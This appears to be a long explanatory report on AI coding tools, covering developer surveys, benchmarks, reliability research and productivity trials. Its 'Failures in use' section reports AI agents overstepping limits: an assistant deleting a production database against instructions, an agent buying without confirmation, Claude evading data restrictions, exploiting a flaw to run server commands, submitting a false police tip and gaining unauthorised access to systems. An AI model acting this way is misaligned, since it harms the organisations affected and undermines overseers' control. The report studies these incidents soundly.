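In JetBrains' survey, 76% of regular AI users said they coded faster. But 58% of developers said they had to spend more time reviewing what AI produced, and 42% said they spent more time correcting or rewriting it. These answers don't establish whether the work as a whole gets faster, because people's own impressions are a poor guide to that.

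However, developers who distrust AI-written code do not always check it. Sonar's *State of Code* survey drew more than 1,100 responses in October 2025, and Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026) says that it recruited partly from the company's own community. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reports that 96% of respondents did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly. Few developers would fully trust a colleague's code either, which is why teams review it. More worryingly, @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that only 48% always checked AI's output before committing it (recording the change in the project). Some of the others were presumably working on prototypes, for which 88% of respondents used AI.

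Sonar sells code-checking software, so it has something to gain from these results. Its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) includes a chapter on its own product, titled "The essential verification layer for AI code". This interest may have influenced which questions Sonar asked and which results it emphasised, though it doesn't make the answers false.

High adoption figures include some AI use that developers consider unnecessary. Atlassian, which sells project management software, surveyed 1,155 developers in 2026. According to IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian* (2026), 41% admitted that they sometimes used AI more than they needed to because they felt it was expected of them, and 60% said that their organisation treated AI use as a sign of productivity.

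### What developers would hand over

JetBrains has also asked which jobs developers would be willing to leave to AI. The answers changed a great deal in a year, as @IT's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」 75％が実感する“雇用の激変* (2026) reports:

| Job | Would leave it to AI, April–June 2025 | Would leave it to AI, May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing application logic | 18% | 50% |
| Writing tests | 55% | 75% |
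| Restructuring existing code | 38% | 60% |
| Reviewing code | 33% | 43% |

Most developers still aren't ready to hand debugging over to AI, but the share who aren't fell from 76% to 54%.

These answers give mixed support to the sceptics' assumption that the need for checking will shrink slowly. Willingness to let AI write the core of a program nearly tripled in a year, so developers' opinions of these tools can go out of date quickly. Willingness to let AI do the reviewing grew much more slowly, rising by ten points.

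Developers may be reluctant to hand over a job to AI for reasons other than its ability. In an early survey, JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence*, developers had to imagine an assistant that performed as well as a person. Even then, 54% said they would write code themselves, and only 17% would delegate it. In the same survey, 82% said they enjoyed writing code, which may be enough to explain the reluctance.

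### Experience and frequency of use

Stack Overflow described experienced developers as the most cautious group in 2025, but the difference was small. 47% of those with more than ten years' experience distrusted AI's accuracy, compared with 43% of those with one to five years. Experienced developers also delegated more in @IT's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？* (2026), where 25% of those with at least six years' experience had agents write more than 80% of their code, compared with 18% of those with one or two years. They were also more likely to give agents specifications and ways to verify the results, much like the careful professionals Huang and colleagues observed.

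JetBrains found a larger difference when it asked developers to compare AI's solutions with their own. Of those with one or two years' experience, 60% thought AI's were at least slightly better, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. @IT takes this to mean that senior developers judge AI more harshly. But senior developers may write better code, which would give AI a higher standard to beat even if everyone judged its work the same way. Even so, nearly half of the senior group rated AI's solutions above their own.

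*Half of developers say AI can code better than most people* (Hill, 2025) reports on a 2025 survey by the research company Clutch, in which 53% of 800 senior developers and engineering managers agreed that AI can code better than most people. Since most people can't code, it is unclear how highly these respondents rated AI's coding ability.

Developers who use AI more often tend to view it more favourably. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 88% of daily users had a favourable view of AI tools, compared with 64% of weekly users and 60% of all respondents. The group sizes imply that only about one in five of those who used AI less than weekly, or never, viewed it favourably. Yepis suggests that some people gave up after a bad early experience or found the tools hard to learn. It is just as likely that people who liked AI from the start use it more, and a survey that asks each person once can't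 separate the two explanations.

Developers who regularly use AI differ on whether it makes their work more enjoyable. In JetBrains' 2026 survey, 55% of respondents felt more creative since adopting AI, but 46% felt less ownership of their code. Marc Backes, a senior engineer at the software company Directus, told Business Insider that he now asks agents to do work he used to enjoy and finds the job "definitely less fulfilling". Willison told the same publication that his work had become "a lot more fulfilling". Backes's dissatisfaction isn't evidence that he is an AI sceptic, since he could feel the same way about a tool that never made a mistake.

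### Who answers these surveys

Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list. Waters (2026), in *Stack Overflow Survey*, points out that its most engaged users are therefore more likely to see the survey and respond. More responses would not correct this bias. If the 17,464 people who answered the question about AI tools were a random sample of developers, the 65.9% would be accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points. But if 60% of developers used AI and were one and a half times as likely to respond as the rest, the survey would find that about 69% use it, whether it had 300 responses or 30,000.

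JetBrains tries to correct for this by setting regional quotas and giving more weight to underrepresented groups, based on employment, programming language and familiarity with its products. Weighting can't correct for differences that JetBrains doesn't measure, such as a greater interest in AI. JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) says that some bias towards users of its products may remain. The problem is worse for surveys openly about AI. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026) quotes a warning that developers who already use and care about AI are probably more likely to fill out one such survey, which had 7,258 respondents.

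Two surveys from 2026 differ widely on how common daily use of agents is. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents used agents at work every day in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) puts the share at 68% of professional developers between May and July. Daily use can hardly have almost doubled in a few weeks. The students and academic researchers in Stack Overflow's sample explain little of the gap, because the share was only 40% even among its developers. The definition of an agent may matter more. In 2025 Stack Overflow had described agents as software that can operate "with minimal to no direct human intervention", and a developer who approves every step might not count their tool as one.

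Another weakness of self-reports is that people may be wrong about their own work. Little was known about whether the changes developers perceived had actually happened, so JetBrains (2026) compared their accounts with two years of logs from 800 developers.

These surveys are good evidence that very many developers use AI heavily and trust it conditionally, since both large samples include thousands who do. Comparisons between groups in the same survey are also fairly informative if the groups had similar reasons for responding. The surveys are much less reliable for estimating an exact percentage of all developers worldwide, or a trend across years in which the question changed.

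### The question about AGI

In the early JetBrains survey, 19% of developers agreed that they worried AGI would be hostile to humans, and 43% disagreed. The results don't show when developers expected AGI, or whether they expected it at all. Some may have disagreed because they thought AGI was impossible.

In 2025 Stack Overflow asked developers to imagine a future in which AI "can do most coding tasks" and to say when they would still want help from another person. Three quarters chose "When I don’t trust AI’s answers", and 4% thought they would no longer need people's help. Because developers were told to assume that AI would progress this far, their answers don't show whether they expect it to.

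The survey item closest to a forecast is a statement JetBrains has used for several years, that AI will "eventually take over the coding process, fully replacing human developers" (quoted in Metaculus' *What percentage of developers will agree with the statement that AI will*, 2025). Agreement rose from 8% in 2024 to nearly a quarter in 2026. It was 37% among developers who often use coding agents, while those who seldom or never use them were far more sceptical.

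The heaviest users were the most likely to expect complete replacement, although most of them still did not agree with the statement. This counts against the idea that daily use teaches developers to dismiss the grander claims about AI. Enthusiasm may explain part of the difference, since people who expect a lot from agents have more reason to use them. The word "eventually" also lets a developer agree while expecting replacement in 2070. Replacing programmers is not the same as AGI, which most definitions extend to a much wider range of work.

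JetBrains may have asked about AGI more directly in 2025. The front page of that year's report advertises "predictions on AGI", and according to JetBrains (2025) the raw data cover more than 500 questions, far more than the published highlights. But none of the surveys described here has a published result for when developers expect AGI, so the extent of their scepticism about it is unmeasured. Surveys of AI researchers have asked for such dates.

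## How reliable deployed models are

Many developers say that they trust AI when they can check its work, so it matters a lot how often they find errors when they check. A model is able to do a task if it ever succeeds, and reliable if it succeeds nearly every time and people can foresee its failures. Demonstrations and record benchmark scores are mainly evidence of ability, but a developer deciding whether to read an agent's code needs to know how reliable the agent is.

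The two can be far apart. Snowflake, a cloud data company, built a test from 65 changes that its own engineers had written and merged. According to Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, the best agent solved 62 of them at least once in three attempts. That sounds nearly perfect, but an agent with only a 64% chance on every attempt would be expected to do as well. Single attempts succeeded 80% of the time when the change was entirely in the language Java, and 55% when it spanned Java and C++. (These two rates seem to pool several agents, some of them cheaper and weaker.)

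### How small errors add up

An agent that works for hours takes many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each step has the same chance p of being right, and errors are independent, the chance of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so 90% of the time. The 99.9% agent completes 1,000 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, so making errors ten times rarer lets an agent do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success.

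Checking a model's work can improve reliability as much as using a better model. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a test after every step lets it fix nine in ten of its errors. Its per-step success rate rises to 99.9%, and its success rate on a 100-step job rises from 37% to 90%. This is probably one reason agents are so much better at coding than at office work, which has nothing like a test suite to check each paragraph.

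In practice errors are rarely independent, and sometimes that helps. An agent might misunderstand one job in ten and get 10% of its steps wrong there, but make no mistakes on the other nine. Its average error rate would still be 1% per step, but it would complete 90% of its 100-step jobs, compared with 37% if its errors were independent. Real agents' errors do seem to cluster this way. With independent errors at a constant rate, the 80% time horizon would be about a third of the 50% one, but estimates for Claude Opus 4.8 put it at about a seventh, so some tasks must be much harder for the model than their length suggests.

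Bunching makes checking less effective, though. A second test that independently caught nine errors in ten would raise reliability from 99.9% to 99.99%, but one that missed the same errors as the first would add nothing. An agent that has misread a request will probably write tests that match its misreading. Another copy of the same model may misread the request in the same way, which limits how far a company can rely on a model to review its own code.

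### Measuring reliability separately from ability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took their definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated it as several properties rather than one. They devised twelve measures in four groups and applied them to 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

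| Part of reliability | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Whether a model succeeds still varies a lot from run to run, and small models are often as consistent as large ones or more so |
| Robustness | Reworded requests, changed data formats and made tools fail | Most models cope well with broken tools, but many do worse when the request is reworded |
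| Predictability | Asked each model how confident it was in its result | Average confidence is now closer to the real success rate, but on GAIA models have not got better at telling which of their answers are wrong |
| Safety | Had another model look for broken rules | The newest models break fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds are still the commonest fault |

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended.

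This is the best direct evidence for the sceptics' view, but it depends partly on how the researchers define consistency. For each task, they take the share of runs that succeeded, p, and calculate (2p − 1)². A model that succeeds in all five of five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. A model that fails every time also scores 1, because the measure is meant to ignore ability. So if a model goes from never solving a task to solving it four times in five, its score on that task falls from 1 to 0.36. Each new generation usually solves some tasks that its predecessor never solved, so the consistency score can stay flat even if the model has become more dependable on everything its predecessor could do.

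Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, and that two models with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. One might always fail on the same recognisable tasks, which a team could keep for people, while the other might fail on different tasks each day. This is a good reply for today's models, but it weakens as accuracy rises. By their own formula, a model that succeeds in 90% of runs overall has a consistency of at least 0.64, and one that succeeds in 99% has a consistency of at least 0.96. High accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency well before it reaches 100%, though it doesn't limit how bad the remaining failures are.

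The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the researchers ran each benchmark with a single harness. Later models, or the same models in a commercial coding agent, might do better.

### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

For most of 2024 and 2025, companies measured their coding agents with SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the benchmark has 500 problems, each from a real GitHub issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model edits the project's code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works.

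In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, which it had created. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI found that three leading models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorised some of the original fixes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*. OpenAI had also audited some of the tests and found that many marked correct solutions as wrong. A model could therefore score well by remembering answers or lose marks for solving a problem in an unexpected way. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

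The Decoder points out that OpenAI might also have had a strategic reason, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate its rivals' scores. That is possible, but the evidence of memorisation also covered one of OpenAI's own models.

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. It is unclear from the scores alone whether coding agents improved enormously or the new benchmark had begun to develop the same flaws as the old one.

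### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

Even a sound test suite checks only whether code works. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass such tests. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They rejected some only because they were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem.

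The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate counts as having half the human rate. The finding of "roughly half" already includes this adjustment. The 68% figure is useful because almost no other study of coding agents has tested human work in the same way. It suggests that many rejections reflect taste, or standards that have changed since the original merge.

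METR doesn't think its result shows a basic limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt each, while a human contributor would normally get feedback and try again. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025.

The coding company Cognition tried to build a benchmark that measures whether a maintainer would merge an agent's code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The requests are short, so the agent has to work out from the existing code what the maintainer would want. The grading includes ordinary tests, as well as checks on whether the agent changed more than it needed to and whether its own tests fail on the old, broken code, as they should. A language model judges style and design against written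 criteria. Failing certain criteria, called "blockers", would stop a maintainer from merging the change, and a solution that fails any of them gets zero.

One task is to write a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. Users would see no difference, and no test of behaviour would find the inconsistency. But if somebody later changed where the function sends its text, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another, so the solution fails a blocker. Many developers would call this a small fault, though each fault of this sort makes a program slightly harder to maintain.

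FrontierCode 2.0 followed in October 2026, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Of the eight models listed in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, and the lowest scored 17.7%. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The share of Fable's solutions that clear every blocker is at least 49% and probably higher, because a solution that clears them all still loses marks for lesser faults. The score is therefore not the chance that a maintainer would merge Fable's code. The developers who wrote the solutions that projects merged would presumably score below 100% on FrontierCode too, but nobody has published how far below. While preparing the tasks, Cognition often found subtle mistakes in those solutions, and its reference solution differs from the original in 80% of tasks. In one case, an agent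 doing the audit found a security hole in the merged code.

Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in what people think of coding benchmarks. Its own model, SWE-2, came sixth of the eight models, which at least makes it unlikely that Cognition designed the test to favour its own model.

### Whole projects

A freelancer's client usually wants a finished product rather than a change to existing code. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real projects that freelancers had done for pay. Graders compare each agent's result with the professional's, and the index is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

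When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic was announcing its own product and may have chosen favourable settings, but that would explain little of such a large rise.

Here too, the agent's score should be compared with a professional's rather than with 100%. A second, equally skilled freelancer who did every project would score 50% if the graders never declared a tie, and more if they did. An agent at 41.3% may therefore be closer, on average, to an ordinary professional than it looks. But a client who hires a professional can usually expect acceptable work or a message explaining the delay, and an average over projects doesn't show how bad the agent's worst results are.

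The index gives no credit for near misses, which are common on long jobs. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, a model has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code, and its version must produce exactly the same output as the original. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks. It took 14 hours to rebuild a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, a job the researchers think would take an engineer two to 17 weeks. No model solved any of the largest tasks, but models that fail a task typically still pass at least 90% of its tests. The remaining failures might take an hour to fix or require a new design, and a developer has to find out which.

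### Failures in use

The most familiar case of an agent damaging a system that a business runs on is from 2025, when an AI assistant made by the coding platform Replit deleted a company's production database, although its instructions forbade this. Rabanser and colleagues mention both this case and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that bought something without the user's confirmation, and argue that their measures would have given warning of both failures. It's easy to match a measure to a failure afterwards, so predicting the next failure would be a better test.

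GPT-6 Astra's security fixes for the game Spawn also damaged a production system, but they could be undone quickly, so they did little harm. How much harm an unreliable agent does depends heavily on what it has permission to do and whether its actions can be reversed.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways that nobody intended, some of them on sites run by US government agencies. Claude got round restrictions on data, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted sensitive forms. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

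The best-known case is a false tip to the police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, it filled in a form to say that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone.

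The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic found it only on 28 September, and the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The delay may matter most, because people can't have been expecting a mistake that nobody noticed for ten weeks, and Anthropic was slow to find it even though it studies its models' behaviour.

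Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", because Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. But people want some persistence. Torvalds complained about the AI that kept telling him to give up on a bug. An agent would be useless for long jobs if it never tried a second route, but if it always finds one, it will sooner or later take a route its user would have forbidden. A reliable agent has to distinguish acceptable routes from forbidden ones, which often depends on things that nobody wrote down.

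The most serious failure during tests of hacking skills came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company then checked its own records and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. People also made mistakes. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

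We can't work out from these incidents how often agents fail, because companies use agents for an enormous number of tasks without publishing the total, and some failures go unnoticed. The incidents are better evidence of the kinds of failure to expect. In several, an agent worked competently towards something nobody wanted. A test of whether the agent could do the task would count that as a success.

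### How fast the gaps are closing

The Remote Labor Index alone can support a case for short timelines or for scepticism about them. The best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in little more than a year. A believer in short timelines would look at the odds of success, which are a fairer measure than percentage points when a score starts near zero. The odds grew about 27-fold, from 1:39 to about 7:10. If they kept growing at that rate, the best agent would reach 90% in under ten months and 99% in about a year and a half. A sceptic would point out that the best agent still fails on 58.7% of the projects, and that its failures would have to become almost 60 times rarer for it to reach 99%.

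Both calculations are correct. The believer's dates deserve little weight because they come from only two data points, but other evidence shows the same trend. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30% of MirrorCode, while Opus 4.7 solved 56%. The growth of time horizons also implies this trend, because if horizons grow tenfold in a year and errors are roughly independent, the error rate per step must fall about tenfold.

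Progress could easily be slower near the top of the scale, because the last projects are likely to be the hardest and graders disagree. If maintainers reject 32% of changes that their own projects once merged, no agent will get them to accept much more than 68% of its changes.

Benchmarks can also make the gap look more permanent than it is, because their designers replace them with harder ones as scores rise. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version of FrontierCode and 45.5% on the new one. Someone who looks only at the newest test will keep seeing the best models fail about half of it, even as the models improve.

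The slow improvement that Rabanser and colleagues found is compatible with the rise in the Remote Labor Index. A model can succeed far more often without getting any better at detecting its own failures, as happened on GAIA. If an agent fails on one task in ten and can't flag which results are doubtful, somebody has to check all ten, rather than just the two or so it might otherwise have flagged. Judging by GAIA, the amount of work that needs checking could shrink much more slowly than the number of errors, which is roughly what sceptical developers assume.

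### How much reliability AGI needs

Definitions of AGI differ in how much reliability they require. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition requires very little, since under it a system can be general and still do most things badly. The test Huang discussed with Fridman, building a billion-dollar company, requires even less because one success is enough. If an agent had one chance in 10,000 of building such a company, 100,000 attempts would almost certainly produce at least one. That would show that the agent can build such a company, but not that it can do so reliably.

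OpenAI's charter is at the other end and requires high reliability, because it describes AGI as "highly autonomous". Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. A developer who reviews the agent's code catches many of the errors, but without review the whole process has the agent's error rate. Matching people "across virtually all cognitive tasks" is nearly as demanding, since an agent has to be as dependable as a person at each kind of task and can't make up for weak judgment with brilliant mathematics.

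Automated AI research might need less reliability. A lab can have agents try a thousand ideas, measure the results and keep the best ten, so it can tolerate a high failure rate as long as its measurements are sound. They aren't always sound, and the winning method in Anthropic's supervision experiment didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. But this tolerance for failure is one reason why AI could transform research at the labs while developers elsewhere are still right to check everything.

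No definition of AGI requires perfection, because people are the standard and people fail too. There are few direct measurements of how often people fail at the same work. METR's 68% is one, and it concerns small fixes, averaging about 17 changed lines, that had already passed a review. For most jobs, agents face strict grading, while the human error rate is a guess. That rate could be high enough that agents will match it sooner than their scores suggest.

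Even if an agent and a person made errors at the same rate, they would not be equally safe to leave unsupervised. METR notes that a human contributor gets comments on a change and fixes it. People also often say when a task is beyond their ability, and different people make different mistakes. If a company gives the work of 1,000 employees to 1,000 copies of one model, an instruction that misleads one copy may mislead all of them on the same day.

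## Whether the tools speed up software work and the wider economy

Even an unreliable agent can save time, and most developers who use AI believe it saves them time. Researchers have tested that belief by comparing work with and without AI, and the best-known experiment found that AI made developers slower.

### METR's 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects typically had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, they were free to pick any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent,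 with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Other studies had counted lines of code or finished changes, which AI can inflate by writing longer code or splitting one job into two. METR avoided this problem by having the developers define each task before it randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a saving of 39%, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

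The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they expected AI to speed up their work when it slowed them down. Screen recordings show that with AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and review the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues think the developers' expertise also contributed to the slowdown, since it was larger on tasks they knew well.

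Willison suspected a steep learning curve, because 56% of the developers had never used Cursor before. The only developer with more than 50 hours' experience of it did get faster. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that earlier studies had found gains among people with no more experience than these developers. Rush also said that heavy users of AI might become worse at working without it, which would make the tools look better than they are. One developer's result is weak evidence for a learning curve, and the trial found a similar slowdown among those who had used Cursor before.

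Becker and colleagues warned against generalising. AI probably helps developers least when they know a large, mature project intimately, and the result is consistent with big gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code. The models used are also long out of date. A more lasting finding is that skilled people can be wrong by about 40 percentage points about how much AI helps them.

### Why the follow-up couldn't settle it

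METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks the following February (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed. On these estimates, a task that would take an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it for the 16 developers in the first trial, and about 49 minutes for the ten who returned.

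METR thinks both probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

Suppose that developer has two tasks of that kind and eight ordinary ones, which each take two hours by hand and 5% less with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and about 19 with AI, a saving of two thirds. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 5%. METR believes only a minority of developers and tasks are missing, which limits the bias, but a small share of tasks can account for most of the time saved.

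METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

The software consultant Rob Bowley complained about posts that presented the 18% as METR's new finding. In *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026), he doubts anyone can still run a practical controlled experiment when everybody uses AI. METR is more hopeful and is considering shorter, better-paid trials and a return to assigning everyone the same tasks. For now, its two trials provide better evidence that AI tools improved during 2025 than of how much the tools help.

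### Speed and value

If a developer would never have done one of the missing 20-hour tasks by hand, the gain from doing it with AI is the value of a result the developer could previously do without, rather than 18 hours saved.

METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. The median estimates were that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, but that matters little to the project.

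Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

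Respondents thought their gain in value had risen from 1.3 times in March 2025 to 2 times a year later. But in Atlassian's survey, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

Records of agents at work have the same weakness as estimates of speed. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate that their work with Claude Code would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long by hand. The researcher considers these figures a soft upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain was substantially lower, partly because people choose to use agents on the tasks that suit agents best.

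These results suggest some caution about the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the autumn. The staff had much better tools than those of early 2025, but people asked about their productivity may think of how fast they do their current tasks.

### Trials inside companies and with students

The first famous figure for how much AI speeds up programming came from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub's Copilot, an early AI assistant, finished 55.8% faster. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) found no productivity figure repeated more often, although this one came from 95 developers doing one small exercise.

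In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three much larger trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers or teams first and to the rest later. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more tasks a week. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the plausible range is about 6% to 46%.

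The trials took place in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot did little more than suggest the next few lines. Developers gained from it, whereas METR's developers slowed down two years later with stronger tools. Experience may explain part of the difference, because less experienced developers gained the most from Copilot and METR had recruited only experts. The choice of measure may also matter. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer submits for review, and Becker and colleagues point out that AI can lead people to submit smaller ones. Microsoft had to end its trial early because the developers without Copilot wanted it too, the same difficulty METR ran into three years later.

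In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. They randomly assigned the students to two groups. One group had an agent that edited their code. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the program themselves.

The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add new features without the agent. The agent group did slightly better at this, but only because they started from more complete programs. Among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Most still preferred the agent. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by 2026, and the participants were students, so the size of the effect may not carry over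 to professionals. Still, the results give some experimental support to Ronacher's worry that teams are losing their understanding of what they build, and they suggest that an afternoon-long trial can miss harm that appears later.

Most trials also compare working with AI to working without it, a choice hardly any developer now faces. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), a November study whose title states its main finding, criticises earlier field experiments for this. If the finding holds up, developers who switch to the model at the top of a benchmark shouldn't expect to finish more work. That is hard to reconcile with the improvement between METR's two trials, unless better agents and more practised users caused it.

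### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computer design and explains why a large gain on one part of a job can be a small gain on the whole:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times faster that part has become. Suppose that coding takes up 40% of a developer's job and becomes five times faster. Out of every 100 minutes, the 40 spent on coding shrink to 8, and the other 60 don't change. The job now takes 68 minutes, so it is about 1.5 times as fast. If coding took no time, the job would still take 60 minutes and be only about 1.7 times as fast.

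The result depends heavily on p, the share of their time that developers spend coding, and estimates of it run from 9% to 61%. Instant coding would speed up the job by a tenth at the low end and make it 2.6 times as fast at the high end.

The formula holds the rest of the job constant, but faster coding produces more code to review, test and maintain. If that raises the other work from 60 minutes to 75, the overall speed-up falls to 1.2, and at 92 minutes it disappears.

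### How much of the extra code reaches users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the gains at each stage of software production. They matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates of output after a developer adopts autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

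| Measure of output | Output after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, so each is a very poor substitute for the other. The square-root formula that converted Anthropic's eightfold rise in code into 2.8 times the output assumes an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.25 and the same equal weights, eight times the code yields only about 1.26 times the output, and further increases in code add almost nothing.

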